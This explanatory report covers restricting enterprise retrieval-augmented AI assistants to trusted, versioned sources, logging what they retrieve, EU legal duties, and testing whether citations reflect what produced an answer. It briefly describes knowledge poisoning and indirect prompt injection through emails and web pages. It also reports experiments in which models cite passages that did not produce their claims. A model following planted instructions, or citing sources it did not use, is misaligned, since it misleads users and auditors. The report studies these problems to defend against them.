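# Restricting retrieval to trusted, explainable sources in enterprise AI systems

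## What does it mean to restrict retrieval to trusted, explainable sources?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches text relevant to a question and gives it to a language model to answer from. Companies use RAG because a model's training does not cover their contracts, policies or correspondence. The software fetches text from sources such as document libraries, mailboxes, databases and web domains. Restricting retrieval means deciding in advance which sources the software may search. A source is trusted when the company has judged its text good enough to answer from. It is explainable when the company can show its owner, its version and the reason for its approval to someone who questions an answer.

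At a hypothetical company with 5,000 staff, a purchasing employee asks the AI assistant, "What are our payment terms for new suppliers?" The assistant can search four sources, which differ mainly in who can write to them.

| Source | Who can write to it | What it holds on the question |
|---|---|---|
| Policy library | 12 editors | Current policy: invoices from newly onboarded vendors fall due after 30 days |
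| Staff wiki | Any employee | A two-year-old page: payment terms for new suppliers are 60 days |
| The employee's mailbox | Anyone who sends an email | A supplier's message: "your terms with us are 14 days" |
| The web | Anyone who publishes a page | A trade magazine's advice: most firms pay new suppliers within 45 days |

The right answer is 30 days.

### From question to answer

Before anyone submits a query, the software splits each document into chunks, passages that are stored and retrieved as single units. *Structure and Diversity Aware Context Bubble Construction for Enterprise Retrieval Augmented Systems* (2026) describes a company system in which each chunk is a spreadsheet row or a PDF paragraph, stored with a record of the document and section it came from. *Comparing Chunking and Embedding Strategies for Turkish RAG Systems* (2026) tests splitting documents at a fixed number of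 characters, where the topic shifts, or according to page layout so that tables stay whole. A bad split alone can make a chunk misleading. For example, if "30 days" is separated from the heading that limits it to new vendors, it looks like a rule for everyone.

An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Developers train such models so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The model that Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) used in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, a test of search over company documents, produces 3,072 numbers per text. When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector **q**, and the software compares **q** with the vector **e** of each chunk. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as:

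$$\text{sim}(\mathbf{q}, \mathbf{e}) = \frac{\mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{e}}{\|\mathbf{q}\| \, \|\mathbf{e}\|}$$

The top line multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom line divides by the vectors' lengths, so only their directions affect the score. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

Suppose the company had indexed everything except the web, and each vector had only three numbers. Say the supplier question is (1, 2, 2), which has length 3, and the wiki chunk is (2, 3, 6), which has length 7. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 2 + 6 + 12 = 20, and 20 divided by 3 × 7 is about 0.95.

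| Chunk | Vector | Calculation | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki page (60 days) | (2, 3, 6) | 20 / (3 × 7) | 0.95 |
| Current policy (30 days) | (2, 1, 2) | 8 / (3 × 3) | 0.89 |
| Supplier's email (14 days) | (6, 2, 3) | 16 / (3 × 7) | 0.76 |
| Holiday calendar | (2, 1, −2) | 0 / (3 × 3) | 0.00 |

The outdated wiki page comes first because its wording is almost that of the question, while the policy speaks of "vendors" and "invoices".

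The software keeps the few best chunks. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) keeps five in its main experiments. The software then places them in the context, which is everything the model receives for one answer: the instructions, the question and the retrieved chunks. The instructions typically tell the model to answer only from the supplied text and to say when that text is insufficient. If the software keeps three chunks, the model receives all three figures (60, 30 and 14 days) and must produce an answer from them.

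The ranking does not depend on which figure is right. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that the standard methods rank on similarity alone, without assessing a source's credibility. They also barely distinguish one number from another. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave 13 embedding models a question such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and two answers that differed only in the figure, a 20% stake and a 5% stake. On average, the models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best result for any model on any number format was 74%. Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, raised a tax deduction in a passage from $15,000 to $65,000 and found a cosine similarity of 0.9998 between the two versions. The supplier question is harder because it contains no figure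 that could favour 30 over 60.

Keyword search is often a good alternative to vector search. Sun and colleagues tested both on 500 questions about a simulated technology company with about 500,000 documents. BM25, a long-established formula that scores documents by the words they share with the question, led to correct answers 68.8% of the time, compared with 51.4% for vector search. Keyword search would not have helped here, because the wiki page also shares more words with the question than the policy does.

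### Prepared indexes and live search

The index in this example is a copy that the company made earlier. An assistant can also use a connector (software that lets it search or read another system, such as a mailbox or ticket queue) or a web search tool to search the original system when a user asks a question. According to Google Cloud's *Introduction to connectors and data stores*, copying the data takes storage and time but can give better search results than searching the original system live.

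A copy can also become outdated. In Google's product, the routine update runs every three hours by default and picks up new and changed documents but not deletions. Only a full update removes deleted documents, and an administrator can schedule full updates of documents as rarely as once a week. If someone deletes the wiki page on Monday morning, the assistant may keep finding "60 days" for days.

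Live connectors avoid that problem. Microsoft's *Federated connectors overview* describes connectors that use the user's own credentials to fetch current data from services such as Notion and HubSpot, and leave no indexed copy in Microsoft 365. If somebody later asks what the assistant read, the original may have changed, and the company then depends on whatever record it kept of the retrieval. This difficulty is greatest with web search, because the company does not control the pages and is not notified when they change.

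Newer assistants also let the model run the search. *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a system built at Microsoft, gives a model tools to search, find phrases within a document and open full documents, in a loop of up to 15 steps. On a benchmark of long web pages, a single search scored 8.4% for ranking the right document first. The loop scored 49.6% with the better of two models, while processing 2.6 times as much text. Gains of that size make the approach likely to spread. Because the model chooses each search based on what it has just read, a restriction on sources must apply to every search and every document the model opens.

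### Permission, reliability and explainability

People often treat three properties of a text as one and call it "trusted": an employee has permission to read the text, it is reliable (correct and current enough to answer from), and the company can explain afterwards where it came from and why the assistant was allowed to use it. A text can have any one of these properties without the other two.

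The trade magazine's page is public, so the employee may read it. But its 45-day term is wrong for this company, which never approved the page and could not show what it contained last Tuesday. Suppose a finance manager once pasted the correct 30-day rule into a private email without naming its source. That text is reliable, but the employee has no right to open the mailbox, and nobody can trace the text to a policy or a version. The policy library also has an archive, open only to its 12 editors, that holds the old policy with the 60-day term. The company can fully explain that document because the archive records its author, its approval and the date it was replaced, but the document is out of date and the employee may not read it.

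Commercial connectors commonly check whether a user has permission to see a document. Microsoft's live connectors, for instance, show users only what they could already see in the original system. The supplier's email passes any such check because it is in the employee's own mailbox, but the 14 days it mentions is still no guide to company policy.

Texts that people can read and trace are wrong often enough to matter. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026) builds its tests around cases such as one where staff correct a figure in chat, in email and then in a revised data sheet, while older notes in another tool keep the original value. Patil describes a deliberate version, in which an insider with valid credentials changes one number in a document and signs it. The document passes a signature check because the signature is genuine.

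A text is explainable through its provenance, the record of its origin and history, including who wrote it, where it was stored and which version the assistant used. The web standards body W3C, in *PROV-DM* (2013), treats responsibility as central to provenance. In its example, a student puts up a web page about a university department, and it may matter much more that the department ordered the page than which student made it. Similarly, the name of the finance director who approved the payment policy is more useful than the name of the editor who typed it. W3C also warns that provenance is hard to state precisely for things that keep changing. "It came from the staff wiki" is therefore a poor explanation, since the page may have had a dozen versions.

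### Allow-lists, deny-lists and trust levels

An allow-list permits only the sources it names, while a deny-list permits everything except the sources it names. A deny-list therefore lets in sources that nobody has considered yet, such as a website a stranger registered this morning. An allow-list keeps that website out, but it also excludes a useful new supplier handbook from the finance team until someone adds it.

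An allow-list also helps with explainability because each entry can include an owner and a reason for approval. Under a deny-list, the only reason for using a source may be that nobody objected to it.

A company can also grade its sources. A trust level labels how far text from a source may be relied on, or how far it may influence the assistant. *Structured Relevance Assessment for Robust Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025) rates sources from A (highly reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for those that cannot be judged. A single grade can mislead because reliability depends on the question. For example, the supplier's email is very good evidence of what the supplier wrote but poor evidence of company policy.

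### What a company gains and gives up

If the company restricts this question to the policy library, the assistant has only the 30-day rule to work from, and 12 known people can change it. If it leaves all four sources open, anyone with an email account or a website can put text in front of the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes attackers who do this through web pages, PDFs, emails and support tickets. They can plant false text for the assistant to repeat (knowledge poisoning) or hide instructions for the model to follow (indirect prompt injection). The survey lists source allow-lists and provenance labels among the defences. Research on protecting text before retrieval is thin. Of the 64 attack studies collected for *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues,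 2026), 42 dealt mainly with planting text before retrieval. Only 4 of the 56 defence studies dealt mainly with the integrity and provenance of the stored text.

Restriction also guards against sources that are merely poor. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, tested a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. The system answered 287 questions twice, once from an archive of editor-approved articles and once by open web search, and five reviewers judged a large share of the answers. They flagged at least one cited source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 35% of the web answers they reviewed. They flagged a source in 6% of the archive answers, but the two rates are not comparable because reviewers could flag archive articles only for being out of date. Web answers with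 flagged sources were as fluent and on-topic as the others, so an employee could not expect to notice a weak source from the prose.

Restricting retrieval to the archive reduced coverage. Reviewers found that web answers addressed the question 91.5% of the time and archive answers 48.5%. Most of the archive failures were explicit statements that the material was missing, which is a fairly harmless way to fail. Where the archive did cover a question, its answers were about as accurate as those from the web, and reviewers more often judged them publishable with minor edits. The gap is partly due to the archive itself, which dates from 2011 to 2013, and a well-kept policy library should do better. Einarsson and colleagues add that whoever maintains the source list gains editorial power over what the service can tell people, a drawback the scores don't measure.

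Restricting retrieval to trusted sources can exclude most of a company's documents. Sun and colleagues simulated a company in which chat messages and emails make up nearly 80% of the documents, and the structured wiki about 1%. A smaller collection is easier to search, and both keyword and vector search found fewer of the right documents as the collection grew from 5,000 to more than 500,000. But some answers exist only in the informal text. If the employee next asks "What terms did we agree with this supplier?", the system cannot answer from the policy library, because the agreement is in the mailbox.

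## What must be recorded so that an answer can be explained later?

Suppose that on 2 June the purchasing employee asks the assistant about payment terms for new suppliers, gets the answer "60 days", and writes that into a supplier's contract. In December an auditor asks where the figure came from.

The assistant may have read the two-year-old wiki page, or a fault in the permission check may have let it open the policy archive, which also holds a 60-day term. An editor may have briefly changed the current policy. The model may also have produced the figure from its training, without using any document. Each cause needs a different repair, and the auditor can't identify the cause from the answer alone. That requires a retrieval record, the stored account of what the software searched, retrieved and gave to the model for that answer.

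Six cyber-security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom addressed this problem in May 2026 in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The guidance warns that when a model plans and acts through tools such as search, the system's architecture can obscure what caused an action. In one scenario, separate agents for planning, retrieval and execution approve payments together and an error occurs. Nobody can tell which component caused it because each agent saw only part of the task and the logs are fragmented.

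### The record, field by field

| Field | Entry for the 60-day answer | Question nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| User and permissions | Purchasing employee; may read the policy library, wiki and own mailbox, but not the archive | Did the employee have the right to see everything the assistant used? |
| Query as rewritten | "payment terms for new suppliers" | Did the software search for what the employee asked? |
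| Sources searched | Policy library, wiki, mailbox | Did the assistant look in the policy library at all? |
| Document identifier | Wiki page 4471 | Which document contained the 60-day figure? |
| Version and content hash | Version 12; hash beginning 9f3a | What did the page say on 2 June? |
| Chunk position | Paragraph 3 | Did the passage lack a heading or warning that stood elsewhere on the page? |
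| Rank and score | First, 0.95 (policy second, 0.89; email third, 0.76) | Why did this passage reach the model ahead of others? |
| Final context | The instructions, the question and all three passages, in order | What did the model have to work from? |
| Model and settings | Model version, randomness setting, length limit | Did a change of model or settings alter the answer? |
| Tool calls | One search per source, no errors, no further documents opened | Did a search fail, or did the assistant open something the search had not returned? |
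| Allow-list version | Version 7, which permitted the wiki | Was the wiki an approved source that day, and who had approved it? |

With the time and the answer added, this record is enough to answer most of the auditor's question. No passage came from the archive, so the permission check worked. The policy passage gave 30 days, so nobody had altered it. The search also found the right rule and gave it to the model alongside two other figures, but the model still answered 60. Better search would therefore not have prevented the error, though removing the wiki page or telling the model which source prevails might have.

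The record does not show why the model gave 60 rather than 30, or prove that the figure came from the wiki page. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners point out that a model may still rely on its internal knowledge after retrieving text, often without any sign of this in the output. They recommend requiring agents to show where the key parts of a response came from. A separate problem is whether such citations accurately reflect what the model used.

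Many assistants search through a shared service account, and if the log names only that account, every search looks authorised. The agencies describe an attacker who takes over a tool connected to a procurement agent, then changes contracts and approves payments. The audit log looks legitimate because a trusted agent carried out each action. The record should therefore name the employee and store their permissions on the day of the search, since someone who moved to the finance team in August can open more documents now than before the move.

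The allow-list needs a version number for a similar reason. If the company removed the wiki from the list in September, an auditor who checks the list in December will wrongly conclude that the assistant could not have used the wiki for an answer it gave before the removal.

Rank and score are most useful when the record includes a few passages that ranked just below the cutoff. If the software keeps three passages and the policy ranked fourth, a record of only the top three would not show whether the search missed the policy or found it and dropped it.

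The content hash is a short string that a standard function computes from a text. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters for a text of any length, and changing "30" to "60" in the text gives a completely different hash. If someone later produces a copy of version 12, the auditor can compute its hash and check that it matches the recorded one. But nobody can recover the page from its hash, so the company must also keep the text.

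W3C's provenance standard, PROV-DM, provides a vocabulary for linking the fields. Its named relations connect three core types: entities (such as a page version), activities (such as a search) and agents (the people, organisations or software responsible). In the example, *wasDerivedFrom* links the stored chunk to version 12 of the wiki page. The search *used* the index and version 7 of the allow-list, and *wasGeneratedBy* links the context to that search. The model run *used* the context and generated the answer, and *actedOnBehalfOf* links the assistant to the employee. An auditor can follow these links from the answer back to a page and its author. PROV-DM does not treat an output as derived from an input just because one activity used the input and generated the output. Someone has to assert the derivation separately. That suits this example, because the model read three passages and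 gave one figure.

The agencies warn that long reasoning chains and large contexts produce large logs, and that much of the content can be repetitive or loosely structured, which makes it hard to find what matters. If each of the 5,000 staff asks ten questions per working day, and each context takes 20 kilobytes (roughly 3,000 words), the company stores 1 gigabyte a day, or about 250 gigabytes a year. An assistant that searches in a loop of 15 steps and logs a context of that size at each step would need almost 4 terabytes a year.

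That is affordable, but much of it would be the same few policy passages copied thousands of times. The agencies recommend storage-efficient logging but don't name a method. One method is to store each passage once, under its hash, and list only the hashes in each record.

### Why a replay can still fail

An auditor needs the record because asking the assistant the same question again in December would search December's documents, not June's. If someone deleted the wiki page in the autumn, the assistant would answer "30 days" and the auditor would see no sign of the earlier error. A library or wiki with a version history can restore the June text, but the June version of a web page may be gone.

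The index also changes, because companies rebuild it when they change how they split documents or which embedding model they use. A new embedding model gives every chunk a new vector, so the policy could now outrank the wiki page even though neither text has changed.

Model providers also retire old models. A company that uses a model through a provider's service then loses access to it, but a company that downloaded an open-weight model can keep its copy.

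Even with the same model and the same context, the answer can vary. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the software usually picks among them at random. A setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies. Setting it to zero removes most of the variation, though small rounding differences on shared hardware can still change the text. Suppose the model answers "60 days" from this context one time in five. The chance that ten replays all miss that answer is:

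$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

Ten failures to reproduce the error would therefore be weak evidence that the model had not made it.

Storing the final context avoids the problems with documents and indexes, because a replay can start from the text the model received in June. The auditor can still read that text if no replay works. If a company could keep only one field besides the answer, the final context would be the best choice.

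### What a commercial search tool returns

A company that buys web search as a service gets part of the record from the provider. Anthropic's *Web search tool* describes a service in which Anthropic runs the searches and returns the model's answer along with the search results and the query that the model wrote. In the documentation's example, the query used to find out when Claude Shannon was born is "claude shannon birth date".

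| Part of the record | What the response contains by default | What the customer must store separately |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The model's search query | The employee's identity, permissions and original question |
| Page | URL, title and page age (when the site was last updated) | The time of the search and a dated copy of the page |
| Text given to the model | Encrypted content | A readable copy |
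| Quotation | Up to 150 characters of the cited text | The passage around it |
| Rules in force | Nothing on why the company approved the site | Any domain filters sent with the request, and the allow-list version behind them |

To continue a conversation, the customer sends the encrypted content back unchanged, and Anthropic's service decrypts it to restore the results to the model's context. An auditor cannot read it. The quotations are readable but short. A 150-character quotation could include the trade magazine's sentence that most firms pay new suppliers within 45 days, but omit a following sentence that limits the advice to large firms.

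Newer versions of the tool add dynamic filtering, in which the model writes and runs code that filters the results before they enter the context. The list of results then includes text the model never read. The model reads the output of that code, which is also in the response, so a customer should save it as well. An optional setting makes responses smaller by omitting the searches and results that the code has finished processing, but this also removes the addresses of pages that the filter discarded. Results from searches without dynamic filtering always come back in full.

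When a search fails, for example because the model has reached its search limit, the service still returns the web status code for success and puts the error inside the response. A search that works but finds nothing returns the same code with an empty list. A company that logs only status codes could not later tell whether a search had failed or had found nothing.

The company could get a readable copy by fetching each page itself straight after the search, but the page's text may by then differ from the search service's copy. Running its own search server is more reliable. Anthropic supports this in a version of its Claude Desktop app for companies that use another provider to run the model. The company's server returns a title, an address and a snippet for each result, and the app uses at most ten results and the first 600 characters of each snippet. Because the text comes from its own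 server, the company can log exactly what it supplied.

The same app sends a record of each search to the company's monitoring system. It leaves out the query text unless an administrator chooses to include it, and it cuts long values short. The app's built-in search server keeps a separate log, which never contains the query text. An auditor with only that log might learn that someone sent a 31-character query and received ten results.

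### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which are those for uses listed in the Act's Annex III and AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of Annex III fields.

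| Provision | Duty or right | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Providers must keep those logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Companies using the systems must keep those logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
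| AI Act, Article 86 | People can obtain an explanation of certain decisions | 2 August 2026 |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | People can obtain information about the logic of automated decisions | 25 May 2018 |

The law firm COBALT reports that the later dates come from an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended timetable. Under the amending text on EUR-Lex, the Act applies to a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

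Article 12 is less specific than the record above and does not mention retrieved documents, versions or hashes. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, logs must cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring by the provider after sale, and monitoring by the company that uses the system. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the reference database that the system checked and the input data that led to a match. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, suggests that logging each model run with its metadata can serve all three purposes.

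The six-month minimum covers only logs under a company's control. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu (Article 19) and the European Commission's *Article 26*, the period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change it. Six months is short for an audit, because a company that kept logs for exactly that long would be deleting its June records when a December audit began.

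*Article 86* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a company's decision and of the main elements of that decision. The right applies when the company bases the decision on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively.

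The amending regulation postponed most of Article 6, which defines high-risk systems, but not Article 86. It is therefore unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027. The Article 86 right also applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the right may have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

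When software alone makes a decision about someone that has legal or similarly significant effects, Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles that person to meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she could obtain a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her personal data into that result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

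By that standard, a company cannot answer a request by sending the person a retrieval record. It still needs the record to write an accurate explanation, because the court asked for the procedure actually applied, which may differ from the one in the design documents.

The 60-day answer falls outside all these duties. Supplier payment terms are not an Annex III use, an employee decided what to put in the contract, and the supplier is a company rather than a person. That changes if a recruiter uses the same assistant to rank job applicants, which is an employment use under Annex III. The GDPR rule can also still apply when a human is involved in the decision. In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, 2023), the court treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself where a lender relied heavily on it.

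### The record as a store of sensitive data

Full records create serious privacy and security risks. Employees ask assistants about illness, grievances and pay, and a question about a mailbox puts other people's emails into the context. Anyone who can read the log can then read those emails without access to the mailbox. The six agencies warn that systems that hold prompts, company documents and access keys together are attractive targets.

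Retention limits reduce the amount of stored text at risk. The company could keep the full text for 90 days, and after that only the identifiers, versions, scores and hashes. The stored context would be gone by the time of the December audit, but the auditor could open version 12 in the wiki's history and check it against the hash. This would not work for the trade magazine's page, which has no version history that the company controls.

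Hashes protect long passages better than short ones. If an email says only "Your terms are 14 days", someone who obtains its hash can hash the same sentence with every number from 1 to 365 and see which result matches. A keyed hash prevents this by mixing a secret key into the calculation, as long as the key stays secret.

The company can also restrict access to the logs. The agencies advise running agents where they cannot write to the logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. These measures stop an attacker from covering their tracks, but not an administrator from browsing. To prevent browsing, the company can show auditors only identifiers and scores at first, require a reason before showing any text, and log each viewing. Storing each passage only once also means that when the company has to erase an email, one deletion removes its text from every record.

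How much text the record must hold depends largely on where the assistant is allowed to search. The policy library keeps its old versions, so a version number and a hash are enough. An employee can delete an email, so the company must either copy private text or accept that it may be unable to explain some answers. The record must also include a copy of any web text the assistant uses. A company that restricts retrieval to sources with a version history can explain its answers from a much smaller record, with little private text in it.

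## Do an answer's citations show what produced it?

Suppose the 60-day answer of 2 June cited version 12 of the wiki page. That version gives 60 days as the term for new suppliers, so the citation is correct. The auditor still doesn't know whether the page produced the answer. Sixty days is a common payment term, so the model may have learned it in training and then attached a passage that happened to match.

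A faithful citation points to a passage that influenced the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) sets three conditions: the document was in the context, it supports the statement, and it causally affected the statement. Earlier evaluations mostly looked at whether the document supports the statement.

Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany. One document in its context names Berlin as the capital, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. The model is faithful if it takes the answer from the first document and cites it. If it answers from its training and then finds a match, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization, it may cite the same document and produce identical output. It may also cite the nightlife document, which contains the word "Berlin".

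A model can easily cite a passage that didn't produce its claim, because it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and the citation usually follows the claim. If the answer already says "60 days" when the model adds the citation, any passage containing "60 days" is a likely match, wherever the figure came from.

### What experiments on citations found

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG. The model answered questions from five Wikipedia passages and cited them. The researchers then added a short phrase from the answer, usually two to four tokens long, to the end of a different passage and asked again. A stray phrase such as "Emperor penguin" is not evidence for the answer, so a model that cites the altered passage for it is probably matching words.

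In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, with four planted words and four sets of questions. They also measured how often the model cited the passage without the planted words, and subtracted that rate.

| Passage that received the planted words | Command R+ cited it (2024) | Qwen2.5-7B cited it because of the planting (2026) |
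|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the question | 12% | 2% to 11% |
| Relevant, but not cited in the first answer | 57% | 3% to 15% |
| Cited in the first answer for another claim | 55% | 11% to 20% |

In one case, Qwen correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. Qwen gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the Ledger article was still in the context.

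The subtraction matters most in the last row. Qwen cited the altered passage in 79% to 90% of cases, counting every citation of it, but the rate was 100% without the planted words because this version of the test selects passages that the model already cites. The table therefore counts only citations attached to the planted claim. Wallat and colleagues had no such control, so their 55% may partly reflect the same selection.

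The newer rates are lower, but they don't show that models have improved, because the two studies used different models, prompts and scoring, and Qwen2.5 dates from 2024. Khan and Bhuyan's test measures how often a model cites a passage after words are planted in it, not how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. They therefore overstate their result when they describe it as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia questions. They also concede that the altered passage contains the words of the claim, so a model that cites it may be obeying the instruction to answer from the passages.

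Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. None was measurably more faithful than the original model, and one was 3 percentage points worse on web text. The test would probably have detected a change of 7 points. Misplaced citations did not lower the reward, which depended only on the answer. The agents worked from fixed passages, though, and might cite differently when they run their own searches.

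Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal signals from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to begin a citation. The result depended heavily on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal representation of its answer mattered less than they had expected. Strengthening the components involved restored over 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the accuracy of the answers. Citing and answering therefore seem to be partly separate processes, at least in a small model answering single-fact questions.

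All these results come from open models well behind the strongest commercial ones, so a company that uses a newer model should run its own tests.

### Checking that a passage supports a claim

Even citation correctness is hard to check automatically. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five automatic checkers over the same cited answers to scientific questions. The checkers rejected from about 3% to 18% of the citations, and most of the difference came from strict checkers rejecting good citations. On claims labelled by people, the most lenient checker accepted 90% of the supported claims and rejected 54% of the unsupported ones, while the strictest accepted 25% and rejected 97%.

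Goo and colleagues recommend setting the threshold from labelled examples. Suppose staff have judged 99 citations unsupported, and a checker scores each one, giving lower scores for weaker support. To catch at least 90% of unsupported citations in future, the company sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and flags any new citation that scores at or below the 90th. This works only if future unsupported citations resemble the labelled ones.

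A checker that compares a claim with the cited passage cannot tell whether the model used the passage. *CiteEval* (2025) reports that a major source of error for an automatic judge was confusing retrieved text with what the model had learned in training.

### Measuring influence by removing text

A more direct test is to take a passage away and see whether the answer becomes less likely:

1. Take the stored context and the original answer.
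2. Use the model to calculate the probability of that exact answer, given the full context.
3. Delete one chunk and calculate the probability of the same answer again.
4. Take the drop as the chunk's influence.

Researchers usually measure the drop in logarithms:

$$\text{influence}_i = \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{all chunks}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{all chunks except } i)$$

If removing the wiki page lowers the probability of "60 days" from 90% to 5%, the page's influence is ln(0.90 / 0.05), or about 2.9. If the probability stays at 90%, the influence is zero. The calculation requires the model's probabilities, which open-weight models provide but some hosted services do not.

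Removing one chunk at a time takes a separate calculation for each chunk and misses the effects of combinations. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove many pieces of text at once, usually sentences, keeping each with a probability of one half. They repeat this with different random selections and fit a linear model to the results:

$$\log \frac{p(v)}{1 - p(v)} \approx b + w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_d v_d$$

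Here *p(v)* is the probability of the original answer, and *v*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* stays in the context and 0 if it is removed. The left side converts the probability to a scale with no upper or lower limit, which suits a linear model. The weight *w*ᵢ is the sentence's estimated influence, and *b* is the estimated value of the left side when every sentence is removed. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes small weights to zero, which is useful here because only a few sentences usually matter to any one statement.

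This keeps the number of removals low. In one example, 32 were enough for a context of 98 sentences. That still takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the answer, although the calculations can run in parallel and the same set can be used for every statement in the answer.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and summarisation with two small models. They measured how far an answer's probability fell when they removed the sentences each method ranked highest, and ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives. *SelfCite* (2025) scored the sentences ContextCite chose as ordinary citations on five sets of documents. ContextCite averaged 64.3 out of 100 with 32 removals and 68.9 with 256, compared with 65.6 for GPT-4o's own citations.

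### When two chunks state the same terms

Suppose the search returns three chunks: the wiki page (60 days), an onboarding guide that copied the 60-day term from it, and the current policy (30 days). The model answers "60 days". Assume that, with or without the policy, the probability of this answer is 90% if at least one 60-day chunk is present and 5% if both are gone.

| 60-day chunks left in the context | Actual probability of "60 days" | Linear model's estimate |
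|---|---|---|
| Wiki page and guide | 90% | 97% |
| Only one of them | 90% | 71% |
| Neither | 5% | 16% |

Removing the wiki page, the guide or the policy alone doesn't change the answer, so each has zero individual influence. An investigator who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the model had answered from its training. But when the wiki page and the guide, which both say 60 days, are removed together, the policy remains and the model answers "30 days".

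The last column comes from fitting ContextCite's formula to all eight combinations of the three chunks, without the LASSO step. The wiki page and the guide each get a weight of 2.57, and the policy gets zero. The method finds both responsible chunks, but it wrongly predicts that removing one of them would reduce the probability to 71%. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this kind of failure when many sources contain the same information. They suggest leaving a few removals out of the fit and checking the fitted formula's predictions against them.

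Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide the credit differently. The method adds the chunks in every possible order and averages how much each one raises the probability. Whichever of the two 60-day chunks comes first produces the whole rise of 85 percentage points, so each averages 42.5. The number of combinations grows from eight with three chunks to about a quadrillion with 50. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) therefore treats the full calculation as feasible only for small numbers of documents. It also points out that documents retrieved for one question tend to overlap, so cases like the two 60-day chunks should be common.

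Either chunk alone was enough to produce the answer, so the equal split only divides credit between them and does not mean that each was half responsible. If the company deletes only the wiki page, the assistant will keep answering "60 days". An investigator should group chunks that make the same claim and remove them together before deciding whether they mattered. This test still cannot show that the guide copied the wiki page. That requires provenance, which traces the error to the wiki page's author.

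### Faster and more accurate methods

Removing parts of the context is slow because the model must process the context again each time. Later methods use attention weights, which the model computes anyway and which govern how much it draws on each earlier token. Simply averaging these weights works for only some models. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses removals to learn which of the model's attention heads (parallel sets of attention weights) to rely on. Training its method, AT2, takes about as much computation as running the model over 64,000 contexts. AT2 then attributes each new answer with less than half the computation of one run, and is about as accurate as a method that needs at least 32 runs.

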